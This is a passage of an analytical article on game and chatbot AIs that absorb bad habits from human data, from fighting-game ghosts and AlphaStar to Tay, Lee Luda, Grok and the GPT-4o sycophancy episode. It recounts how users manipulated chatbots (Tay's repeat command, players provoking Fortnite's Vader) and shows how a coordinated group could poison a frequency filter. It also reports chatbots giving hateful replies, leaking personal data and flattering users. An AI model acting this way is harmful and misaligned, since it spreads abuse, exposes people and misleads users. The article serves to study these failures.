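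Practicing with a cooperative friend causes a similar problem. Neal warns players not to let a friend hit them with combos just to practice combo breaking, because the Shadow will learn to stand still and get hit. Someone who trains mostly against other Shadows will also record many tricks that work only on Shadows. In the thread *Shadows AI retrospective discussion*, a player preferred Shadows to any other computer opponent but found them much easier to beat than their owners, because a person can quickly adapt to a Shadow's patterns and the Shadow cannot adapt back. Neal claims that Shadows do adapt, but only in ways their owners have already shown them.

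This problem would be easier to fix than ramming in Forza, where Turn 10 had to guess whether a collision was deliberate. In a fighting game, there is no doubt whether the opponent was a person or a program. The studio could leave matches against the computer out of the training data, or record the type of opponent in that data so that the ghost used its owner's anti-computer tactics only against computers. The first solution would leave people who never play online without a ghost.

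### Pooling many players in Street Fighter 6

Capcom avoided the problem in Street Fighter 6 by basing computer opponents on ranked matches, which people play online against each other. It added these opponents, called V-Rivals, in September 2024. IDC Games' *Virtual Rival* (2024) reported that Capcom built them from the ranked matches of millions of players. According to Kotaku, the player chooses a character, rank and control type, and the game generates a matching opponent.

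A V-Rival copies many players at once, so no one person's habits dominate and players are unlikely to meet a spammer. But it may start one person's plan and continue with another's, and that inconsistency may make it easier to beat. In 3rd World Geeks' *I'll Review Anything* (2024), a player who had taken almost every character to Master rank through V-Rivals called it nothing to brag about, since no online opponents were involved. One player's success is weak evidence that V-Rivals are easy to beat, because all that practice may also have made the player better.

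Capcom later added V-Rivals that copy a single person. Gundroog's *Woshige Appears As A Special V-Rival In Street Fighter 6* compares them to Tekken's ghosts. Woshige is the professional player Ryuichi Shigeno, who had by then joined Capcom's staff. Quintanilla's *Haitani Joins Street Fighter 6 Battle Hub as Special V-Rival* reports a similar event with Haitani, another Japanese professional. Capcom chooses whom these V-Rivals copy, which keeps out pranksters but prevents ordinary players from fighting copies of their friends.

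### Choosing matches, retraining and sharing

Killer Instinct's main safeguard is a button marked "Save Shadow Data". A match affects the Shadow only if the player saves it, so players can leave out silly matches with friends. But they may save only the matches that make them look good, because Shadows earn points and appear on leaderboards. Neal advises against saving crushing victories, which are short and contain very little defense, and recommends close fights with strong opponents. In the thread *Shadow Lab and Shadow Points Questions*, one player had decided to save everything, so that the Shadow would have good and bad days like its owner.

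Another player in that thread gives the best account of retraining. The player's Shadow, a Chief Thunder, had lost to a Spinal (another character) that blocked often. The player fought the Spinal again, used overheads and jump-ins to get past its blocking, and saved the matches. When the Shadow next fought the Spinal, it used the overhead and won. One fight is weak evidence, but the player had identified a missing tactic, and the Shadow used it after being taught.

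Removing a habit from a Shadow takes longer than adding one. Neal's manual describes no way to delete a single bad lesson, and a player in *Encouraging more players to train/upload their Shadows* says the only way to stop a Shadow from doing something is to keep updating it. If a Shadow's choices depend on how many recordings it has of each action, an old habit loses influence only as new recordings outnumber the old ones.

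Tekken 8's ghosts may forget faster. According to Automaton's *Tekken's Katsuhiro Harada wants future fighting games, including Tekken, to be freed*, project leader Katsuhiro Harada said in 2024 that they learn through Q-learning. This is a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it as rewards come in:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

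Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. α sets how far the value moves each time, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The article does not explain what earns a reward. It presumably depends on matching what the owner did, because a ghost rewarded for winning would learn to win, not to resemble its owner.

In the simplest version, γ is 0 and α is 0.1. Each time the situation arises, the value of the player's action moves a tenth of the way toward 1 and the values of the other actions move a tenth of the way toward 0. The ghost takes the action with the highest value. The table shows how many times a player must demonstrate a new action before the ghost switches to it, both for this ghost and for one that stores every recording and takes the most common action.

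| Times the player showed the old habit | Ghost with running values | Ghost that counts recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 50 | 7 | 51 |

A ghost with running values soon drops even an old habit, but it picks up mistakes just as quickly. GGRecon's *Tekken 8 Super Ghost Battle explained* warns that your own ghost will copy your errors if you fight it while learning a character, and may take some time to unlearn them. The guide suggests experimenting against a ghost of a different character, because those fights add no data.

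The studios also differ in how they share ghosts with strangers. Neal tells players whose Shadows attract few challengers to check their Xbox privacy settings, which can hide a Shadow from people who are not friends. Gamer Matters' *Street Fighter 6 Will Let You Fight Against AI Bots* reports that players can consent to Capcom's use of their data. Tekken 8 uploads ghosts automatically, and Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8* explains that players can fight the ghost of anyone in the same online lobby. An irritating ghost mostly bothers people who chose to fight it. Killer Instinct's survival mode is closer to Forza, because it picks a series of strangers' Shadows for the player to fight.

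### Can people tell the copy from the original?

In his University of Bremen dissertation, *Deep Player Behavior Modeling*, Pfau (2021) tested copies of individual players more formally than the studios seem to have done. For the online role-playing game Aion, he trained a neural network to give each skill a probability based on information about the player, the opponent and the skills the player had recently used. In his first version of the system, the agent took the player's most likely action among those possible at that moment. Prediction accuracy leveled off after two or three sessions of play.

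In another game, Korona:Nemesis, players fight with elements such as fire and water. Pfau had agents stand in for players during matches and asked people in an in-game survey whether they had noticed a bot. He concluded from his studies that the agents had become indistinguishable from the people they copied. But a survey about bots mainly shows whether an agent seems human, and someone who has never met the player cannot judge whether it seems like that player. An agent that always took the most likely action would also leave out an occasional trick that a friend might recognize the player by.

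People who know a player well are better judges. Harada described one such case at the 2025 Game Developers Conference, according to GamesRadar+'s *After preserving the AI ghost of a fan's late brother*. A Tekken 8 player asked Harada for a copy of his late brother's ghost because fighting it felt like playing against his brother. The player must have known his brother's style, but he also knew whose ghost it was, which may have influenced his judgment.

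As with Drivatars, a fair test would hide the names. Each of twenty players could fight five ghosts, one of them trained by a close friend, and try to pick out the friend's. Guessing would give about four correct answers, and the chance of twelve people getting it right by luck would be about 1 in 10,000. The studio could then repeat the test with ghosts trained only on the friends' matches against computer opponents. If far fewer people recognized their friends, the studio would know how much of a player's style depends on having a person to fight.

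## Research agents trained on strangers' play: The Restaurant Game and StarCraft II

A player can judge whether a friend's ghost plays like the friend, but nobody knows thousands of strangers well enough to judge an agent trained on their play. Most such agents come from research groups, though, which publish how they collected and cleaned their recordings. The Restaurant Game, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had to cope with players who stole the cash register. AlphaStar, an agent that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from experts who click far more often than they need to.

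### Strangers in a virtual restaurant

Jeff Orkin had programmed characters for commercial games before he became a doctoral student at MIT, and he had found convincing social behavior hard to write by hand. He decided instead to record people behaving socially and build characters from the recordings. In February 2007 he and his supervisor, Deb Roy, put The Restaurant Game online. According to the invitation quoted in the blog post *Restaurant Game*, every player would be credited as a designer of a future game, and the project would rank players by how well they played their roles.

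The game paired two strangers as waitress and customer. The waitress was told to earn money and the customer to have dinner, with no further instructions. They typed to each other and could pick up, sit on or bite almost any object. Orkin and Roy (2007), in *The Restaurant Game*, report 6,651 games by 7,504 people, and they analyzed the 5,200 that players completed in the first four months. An average game lasted ten minutes and contained about 85 physical actions and 40 lines of dialogue.

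Orkin and Roy kept players from seeing each other's usernames because people with no reputation to protect are freer to act a part, though they are also freer to misbehave. In more than a few games, a customer stole the cash register. Other customers sat on the tables or picked up the flower vases. One tried to leave without paying and take the waitress home with him, and in another game the two players worked together to fill the restaurant with pie and beer. People who knew the game's software tried a cheat command that killed their character and brought it back, which wrecked the scene. Some of the odd behavior was harmless and inventive, such as carrying the kitchen's fruit bowl to the bar and making a margarita in the blender.

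### Working out what usually happens

Orkin and Roy wanted a program to learn from the logs what normally happens in a restaurant. The program first turned each log into a list of actions, recording who did what to which object and in what circumstances, such as a seated customer picking up a salad from a table. Many actions differed only in the object, so the program grouped objects that players treated alike. It put salmon with steak because customers ate both and waitresses fetched both from the kitchen counter. This reduced the number of distinct actions from 11,206 to 7,086.

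The program then counted how often one action followed others. The probability of action c after actions a and b is

P(c | a, b) = (games containing a, b, c in a row) ÷ (games containing a, b in a row)

In the researchers' example, a customer sits down and then looks at the menu in 3,000 games, and eats next in 1,000 of them, so the probability of eating at that point is 0.33. Multiplying these probabilities across a whole game estimates how likely that game is. For sequences it had never seen, the program used the frequencies of shorter ones. Orkin and Roy called the resulting model a Plan Network.

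The version that agreed best with human judgment used sequences of four actions or two words, and the words made up 75% of a game's score. The words could reveal misbehavior that didn't show in the actions. In the game where the customer wanted to take the waitress home, the eating and the bills looked ordinary, and the actions alone scored above 0.09. Adding the dialogue lowered the combined score to below 0.03.

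To chart normal behavior, the researchers removed unusual behavior in two steps. They first discarded every game that scored 0.04 or less, about 35% of the total. In the remaining games, they kept a transition from one action to the next only if it appeared in more than 6.5% of games, which removed about 98% of the different transitions. The remaining transitions described a waitress's job quite well. She clears the tables, hands a menu to the customer who sits down, serves the food, brings the bill and puts the payment in the register.

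To test the first filter, ten people read the logs of 300 games that the program had not learned from and rated each from 1 to 7 for how typical it was of a real restaurant. The program's scores followed these ratings only loosely, with a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The table leaves out 51 games that the raters considered neither typical nor unusual.

| Raters' verdict | Games | Filter kept | Filter discarded |
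|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 132 | 99 | 33 |
| Unusual | 117 | 32 | 85 |

Filtering reduced the share of unusual games in the table from 47% to 24%. The filter might do somewhat worse on new games, because Orkin and Roy seem to have chosen its 0.04 cutoff using the same ratings.

Some typical games failed because the players chatted about things other than the restaurant, and the unfamiliar words lowered the score. The game with the pie and beer passed because each order was normal, and a program that looks at four actions at a time cannot detect that the tables are already covered in pie. Orkin and Roy add that it couldn't detect missing events either, so it might accept a game in which the customer walks out without ordering.

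### Why frequency filters out some bad behavior

Orkin and Roy write that players' odd behavior tends to "wash away statistically". This happened even though 39% of the games the raters read were unusual. The players were odd in many different ways, and each was rare.

If 40% of games contained one stunt each, and players chose equally among k kinds of stunt, each kind would appear in 40% ÷ k of the games. The 6.5% rule would then remove every stunt if there were at least seven kinds, and none if there were six or fewer.

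| Kinds of stunt | Share of games with each | Stunts that the 6.5% rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | All |
| 7 | 5.7% | All |
| 4 | 10% | None |
| 1 | 40% | None |

Players misbehave equally often in every row, but the rule works only if they misbehave in different ways. The rule would have done little against ramming in Forza, where many players had the same bad habit.

A coordinated group can also defeat the rule. If 5,000 games are free of a stunt, adding 348 games that contain it would raise its share above 6.5%. Stealing the cash register takes only one player, so 35 people could do this in less than two hours by each playing ten games with unsuspecting partners. The first filter would also gradually stop flagging theft, because it compares each game with what is common in the recordings, and theft would now be common.

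Frequency also doesn't show whether an action is good. A waitress almost never picks up the fruit bowl, but when she does, she puts it on a table 63% of the time, and in some games she offers the fruit for free. The 6.5% rule would remove these free offers along with the thefts. In a 2011 talk, Orkin described a different approach, in which people labeled the recorded games and a planning program used thousands of the labeled recordings. A person reading a log can tell a free bowl of fruit from a theft, even when both are rare.

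### The waitress that came out of the logs

The 2007 paper described what people did but did not produce a character. Two years later, Orkin and Roy's *Automatic Learning and Generation of Social Behavior from Collective Human Gameplay* presented a system that used the games of more than 11,000 people to generate actions and dialogue during play. Their 2010 paper, *Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game*, describes a later version that could control either the customer or the waitress and planned its actions using patterns from recorded games.

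In a number of runs of the 2009 system, the characters went to the bar and ordered beer endlessly. They had no long-term memory, so they could not account for how much they had already ordered. Ordering a drink is normal at a bar, so a short memory can produce this behavior even from recordings of well-behaved players, and the behavior alone doesn't show that the characters learned it from rowdy ones. The AI waitress handled cooperative customers better than strange ones.

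In *Collective Artificial Intelligence*, Orkin (2013) evaluated a waitress character that could talk with a person by text or speech and was based on more than 10,000 recorded performances. He concluded that the method supports significantly open-ended interaction, and he used focus groups to learn what would make the interaction more engaging.

### AlphaStar and the top 22%

DeepMind filtered its recorded games by the players' skill. In Blizzard's StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and the online service rates players by their results. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published in October 2019. The team took 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, and trained the agent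 to predict each action they took. It then trained the agent further on 16,000 games in which the winner was rated above 6,200. In one type of match, this second step raised the agent's win rate against Elite, a strong built-in opponent, from 87% to 96%.

Imitation alone made the agent better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, in which versions of the agent played each other for 44 days and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. By the end, AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked players.

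During this second stage, the agent received a penalty when its choices differed from those of the policy trained on human games, and it sometimes received an extra reward for following a strategy from a recorded game. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in a simplified setup. They scored each version on a scale where a program that never acts gets 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent gets 418.

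| Use of human data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the reward for following recorded strategies | 1,540 |

The penalty improved the agent a great deal, but it could also preserve useless habits. In its common form, such a penalty is

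D = Σₐ h(a) ln [h(a) ÷ p(a)]

where h(a) is the probability of action a under the policy trained on human games and p(a) is its probability under the current agent. Suppose that at some quiet moment people repeat the command they have just given half of the time and do something new the other half. An agent that repeats the command 40% of the time pays a penalty of 0.02. One that repeats it 10% of the time pays 0.51, and the penalty grows without limit as the share approaches zero. If the useless command does the agent little harm in the game, it will repeat the command a little less often than people do but won't stop.

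### Did AlphaStar copy useless clicking?

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professional players, TLO and MaNa. DeepMind announced the result the next month, and many viewers objected that the agent had controlled its armies faster and more precisely than a person can.

Professional players click constantly, often with no effect on the game, which players call spam clicking. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes an example from the replays. MaNa's fastest five seconds in the second match, at a rate of 615 actions a minute, came early on, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers.

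The commentator Aleksi Pietikäinen blamed spam clicking for AlphaStar's speed. Boing Boing reported his argument that the agent had learned the habit from human recordings and could not unlearn it, so DeepMind had to raise the limit on its clicking. In his account, the higher limit also allowed the agent bursts of superhuman control in battle.

DeepMind supported only the first part of this. In a public Q&A after the matches, its researchers said the agents often repeated move commands and flickered the camera needlessly, and that imitation may have been the reason. They said they had taken the action limits from human statistics. The agent could take up to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute, but no more than 300 in a full minute.

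Korzekwa found that AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where he saw no useless clicks. It exceeded 500 actions a minute for more than five seconds on six occasions. After discounting spam and routine commands, he could not confidently say that any professional had passed 400 to 450 in combat. In the LessWrong thread *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a commenter pointed out that the two accusations conflict. If the agent's clicks were spam, they did not help it and its speed in battle was less impressive than it looked, but if they were effective, it had not merely copied a bad habit.

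The same commenter described one way both could be true. If an early agent wasted half of its clicks and needed 25 useful ones in a five-second fight, DeepMind would have had to allow it 50. If the agent later learned to stop wasting clicks in fights, it could make 50 useful ones, more than any person could manage. This is possible, but the replays cannot show why DeepMind chose its limits. DeepMind does not seem to have published a comparison with an agent trained under the same limit on recordings without the redundant clicks.

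Before AlphaStar played on the public servers in the summer of 2019, DeepMind restricted its reflexes to make the contest fairer, according to Scientific American. The October paper gives the new limit as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Exact repeats apparently did not count, so an agent could still have spammed a command without using up its allowance. In Vinyals and colleagues' simplified setup, higher limits made the agent weaker, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of its units and learned fewer strategies.

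Some of what the agent learned from people made its play fairer. It could select any group of units on the map at once, which human players cannot do as freely. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit this ability, and they attribute this to its training on human games.

Choosing recordings by skill removes beginners' mistakes but keeps any habits strong players share. It may even have made spam clicking more common in the data, since a player who makes hundreds of clicks a minute can make more unnecessary ones than a beginner. Ratings also depend only on winning. If Turn 10 had trained its Drivatars only on the fastest Forza players, it would have excluded people who crash because they can't steer, but kept anyone who had learned to win by ramming.

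### Agents trained on gameplay video

Blizzard's recordings contain every command that a player gave, but ordinary gameplay videos do not. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos in which the player had added a small picture of a controller that lights up whenever they press a button. The team, from NVIDIA and several universities, collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a program to read the button presses from the picture. In tests it read them correctly in 96% of frames. The team then used behavioral cloning to train an agent, also called NitroGen, to play more than 1,000 games, with the controller picture blanked out so that the agent could not learn to copy the button presses from it.

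NitroGen's developers deliberately included both casual players and experts, and they filtered the videos by how busy the player was. When they used all the footage, the agent predicted "do nothing" too often, so they kept only the stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half of the time, which left 40,000 hours. Excessive idleness is a sort of inherited bad habit, and it can reinforce itself. NitroGen sees a single image of the game before choosing its next 16 actions. If it stands still in a quiet place, the next image will look much like the last one, and it will probably stand still again.

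The filter was meant to remove idleness, but it may have encouraged useless button presses. It counts a player who hammers a button while waiting for a door to open as busy, but not one who stops to think. AlphaStar's critics worried about similar clicks in the training data.

The choice of source could also bring in exploits. Magne and colleagues write that the controller pictures were originally most common among speedrunners, though their use has since spread. Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, often by using flaws in the game to skip parts of it. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because it comes from only 818 people, an average of about 87 hours each. One prolific player's habit could therefore appear in much of the footage for a less popular game.

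Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen on 30 tasks, such as defeating a boss or reaching a certain place, in ten games, and people judged whether it had succeeded. An agent can hammer buttons or slip through a wall and still reach its goal, so a good score does not rule out either habit.

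## Chatbots that repeated their users: Tay, Luda and AI Dungeon

AlphaStar and NitroGen learned from commands and button presses, where a bad habit mostly wastes time. Chatbots learn from what people write, which can include slurs and other people's addresses. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of its launch in March 2016. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, made hateful remarks and gave out personal details in the weeks around New Year 2021. Later in 2021, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon angered its players with a filter against some of the sexual stories the game was helping to write. The claim, often made, that such programs picked up their behavior from their users is true of Luda's training data but much less certain for Tay.

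### Learning and steering

A language model is a program that predicts which words come next in a text, and most recent chatbots are built on one. It can be treated as a policy, like that of a game character:

reply = π_θ(o)

Here o is the text the model receives, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. θ stands for the settings fixed in training. The reply may vary between attempts because most chatbots pick their words partly at random.

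A chatbot learns from its users when the developer trains the model on their messages, which changes θ and makes the chatbot slightly different for everyone from then on. Users steer a chatbot when their words only become part of o, which affects the replies in that conversation but leaves θ the same. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate steers it, but it won't talk like a pirate to the next user.

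You can usually tell them apart by starting a new conversation from another account and checking whether the behavior is still there. The test is less reliable if the program looks up other people's posts before it answers, because those posts can also influence its answers.

### What Tay was for, and what happened to it

*Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a post by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, describes Tay as a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. A similar chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China, and Microsoft wanted to see whether the idea would work in a very different culture. The company added filters to Tay and tested it with several groups of users. According to Hobson, Tay drew mainly on public data that the team had anonymized, cleaned and filtered, and a staff that included improvisational comedians wrote some of its material.

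Tay went online on Wednesday 23 March, and Microsoft shut it down on Thursday. It posted more than 96,000 tweets in a day, according to the blog Smerity, which is more than one a second and too many for anyone to check. Some praised Hitler, and one claimed that George W. Bush was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Microsoft presented Tay as a chatbot that learned from conversation. Its pitch, quoted by Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." After Tay posted offensive tweets, the company emailed a statement that called it "a machine learning project" and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces the statement. Most people concluded that trolls had taught Tay racism.

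Many of the tweets had a simpler cause. Walker (2016) reported in the magazine Reason that if you told Tay to repeat after you, it would post whatever you typed next. People soon discovered this and gave it the most offensive lines they could think of. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, argued on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that the real failure was poor quality control. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, Thomas believed that Tay used ALICE, an open-source chatbot made of hand-written rules, or something similar. He thought Microsoft had added rules against trolls but had forgotten to remove the one that repeats text on request. He presumably inferred this from Tay's replies, and Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed it.

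The command does not explain everything Tay posted. Zeus News reported that Tay had called Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and made a transphobic remark about her in another, without being asked to repeat either. Tay could have learned these opinions from users, but a program trained on public posts would have had both in its data from the start. Smerity considered this data Tay's major flaw and argued on the blog that many of the replies that attracted attention were almost exact copies of older posts, including a witty reply that duplicated a response from a month before.

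### How much did Tay learn?

Tay had little time to learn from its users. Suppose Microsoft had started it with 10 million public posts and it then received 32,000 hostile messages, about a third as many as the tweets it sent. If it gave every message equal weight, the hostile ones would make up 0.3% of its data, too few to change its general character. But they could have had a large effect on a narrow subject. If 500 of the original posts and 2,000 of the hostile messages mentioned a particular celebrity, the hostile ones would make up 80% of Tay's data on that person.

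Microsoft's records could show which explanation is right, because each predicts something different about who receives an offensive phrase and when.

| Source of the phrase | Who can receive it | When it can first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat command | The user who typed it | Immediately |
| Steering | People in the same conversation | Later in that conversation |
| Learning from users | Strangers as well | After the program has updated itself |
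| Old posts in the data | Anybody | From launch, before any user types it |

The best evidence that Tay learned from its users would be a phrase that was missing from the original data, that one group of users typed, and that Tay later used with people who had never typed it. Microsoft does not seem to have published such a case. Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify, and called the company's failure to foresee the attack a critical oversight. Because he described a single weakness that Microsoft was working to fix, he seems more likely to have meant the repeat command than a gradual change in Tay's character, but he also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

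It is unclear from published sources how much Tay learned from its users and how much it repeated on request. The repeat command is the best-documented cause, and it would have produced the same scandal even if Tay had been unable to learn.

### Luda and the private messages

Luda learned before its release, from people who did not know they were teaching a chatbot. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, and that people complained of racist, homophobic and ableist language. Kim (2021) wrote in The Korea Times that it also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

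Scatter Lab developed and ran Luda using conversations from users of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed people's relationships from their chats on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the total was 9.4 billion conversations from about 600,000 people, who had not given prior consent. That is nearly 15,700 per person, so the figure presumably counts individual messages. Users who submitted a chat also submitted the other person's messages, and that person may never have heard of the app.

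The personal details are strong evidence that the messages shaped Luda's replies, because a program is very unlikely to guess a real person's address. The hateful remarks are weaker evidence because, although private messages surely contain such remarks, a user can also steer a chatbot toward them with a leading question.

The two faults also need different remedies. Deleting whatever is rare, as The Restaurant Game's researchers did, would have removed one person's bank account number but not an insult that thousands of people use.

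South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. On 28 April it found Scatter Lab guilty of eight violations of the country's data protection law, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The company had to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900, or roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages it had used) and was ordered to correct its practices. It was the first company in the country to be punished for indiscriminately using personal information in AI. A Seoul court also ruled on a class action on 12 June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

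Scatter Lab later relaunched Luda. The regulator had objected to how the company obtained and used the messages, so filtering Luda's replies alone would not have satisfied it. Getting consent alone would not have made the chatbot polite either, because people who agree to share their messages also write insults.

### AI Dungeon and its filter

In AI Dungeon, the player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. The Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019 with technology from OpenAI (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). Latitude had trained the model further on interactive stories written by members of the public. Within six weeks the game had more than a million players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

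Some players wanted sexual stories and steered the model toward them. Others reportedly received sexual material without asking for it, though the evidence for this is thin. On Wikipedia's *Talk:AI Dungeon* page, one contributor mentions reviewers who had noticed it, and another claims that the training data contained much of what Latitude was trying to block. If both are right, the game learned this behavior from its training stories, since a model trained on many stories that turn sexual will sometimes take a harmless one in that direction.

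Even if the model rarely did this, many players would be affected, because they play for a long time. If each passage the model writes had a 0.5% chance of introducing sexual material unprompted, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 passages would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The passage would also become part of the text that the model continues, making further sexual material more likely. A player could prevent this by removing the passage from the story, but somebody reading the story afterwards might not be able to tell whether the player or the model had introduced the sexual material.

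In 2021 OpenAI prohibited content depicting the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude agreed with the rule but had very little time to comply. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* explains that it could either quickly write its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude released its own filter in April because it feared a shutdown.

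Players objected that the filter blocked innocent stories. TechSpot reported that it stopped one player who typed a sentence about an "8-year-old laptop". They also objected to the loss of privacy, because they had written many of the stories for themselves and now feared that Latitude's staff would read them. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

The two complaints are connected. Suppose one story in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the filter catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 stories, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,998. Staff who read every flagged story would read about 22 harmless ones for each one that broke the rule, so even a filter that flags only 2% of harmless stories can feel like surveillance to players.

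Latitude later conceded that its filter was "poorly executed" and that players were right to be upset. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the compromise Latitude announced in August 2021. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass the request to Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. This kept the story going, though Latitude admitted that the switch would cause players other problems.

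### Darth Vader swears back

In May 2025, Fortnite players got a Darth Vader character to swear, though it had not been trained on anything they said. Epic Games had added the character, which players could recruit and talk to by microphone. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote its replies, and another program spoke them in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones.

Within hours, players were competing to make Fortnite's AI Darth Vader say something terrible. In a clip described by Kotaku, the streamer Loserfruit used two swear words while asking Vader about food, and he repeated both as he told her that such vulgarity did not suit her. In another clip, he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Epic said he had been answering a question about carcinogens.

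According to *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader*, Epic says it does not store players' audio or train AI models on their conversations with Vader. Outsiders can't check this, but steering is enough to explain the clips. Loserfruit's words were part of the text Vader was answering, and he used them in his next sentence.

Epic's remedy also fits the explanation that players steered Vader rather than taught him. Epic said it had fixed the swearing immediately, which it could do by changing Vader's instructions or filters without retraining Google's model. It also made Vader leave the squad of anyone who repeatedly tried to make him break the rules, and that player could not recruit him again in the same session. If Vader learned from players, this would not be enough, because he would carry what that player had taught him to the next squad.

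In April 2026, Epic let outside Fortnite developers experiment with their own AI characters, but not yet publish them. According to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), these characters can remember what has happened in a game session and change their behavior accordingly. A player might therefore steer a character for a whole session, even if its underlying model never changes.

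### Grok and the posts it was answering

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention it in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. According to the apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

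In its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI attributes the behavior to three instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI says it found them by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault disappears. The instructions led Grok to give priority to earlier posts in a thread and reinforce any hate speech in them.

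An ablation is much better evidence than a resemblance between a chatbot and its users, but xAI did not publish its ablation results with its explanation. Some of the antisemitic replies appeared without clear prompting from users, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-semitic posts*. The instruction about political correctness could account for some of these. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model, which does not fit well with xAI's statement.

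Both explanations could be partly right. An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* pointed out that a model trained on such content can mimic its worst authors. In the formula, training set θ, which made such posts possible, and the instructions and the thread, both part of o, made them likely. Removing the instructions would end the episode, but Grok could still write such posts if somebody found another way to ask.

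People do find other ways, though apparently not often. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.1 million posts from threads in which Grok took part between March and October 2025. Software that detects toxic language flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, and three people then read them all. In most cases, the user had either asked Grok to play a character, such as the rapper Snoop Dogg translating a message of condolence with added swear words, or had sworn and Grok had answered in the same style.

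The true rate is probably higher. The software flagged no threats and no attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before the team could collect them, and xAI said at the time that it was removing posts. The researchers also sampled only about 150 conversations every six hours that month, which would give them roughly 400 from the 16 hours of the fault.

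Steering can also turn into learning later. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, reports that xAI gives Grok data from X both in training and while it is answering. If a user provokes a hateful reply and xAI then trains a new model on that thread, the reply becomes an example for the new model to imitate, and it can affect people who never saw the exchange. xAI could prevent this by leaving Grok's replies, and the posts that provoked them, out of the training data.

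## Assistants trained on user ratings and conversations

An AI system can learn from its users without copying what they write. When somebody presses the thumbs-up button under a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI can train the assistant to give more replies like it. This user feedback can make an assistant worse even if nobody is trying to corrupt it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the assistant sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

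A Drivatar that learned to ram had recordings of people ramming. Assistants instead learned to flatter from users who gave a thumbs-up to flattering replies the assistant had written itself. The creature in Black & White is closer to an assistant, because it could learn to eat villagers if its player stroked it after it ate one. But the creature had one player, who lived with the result, while an assistant's ratings come from many people and change the replies everyone gets.

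### From a heart to a changed assistant

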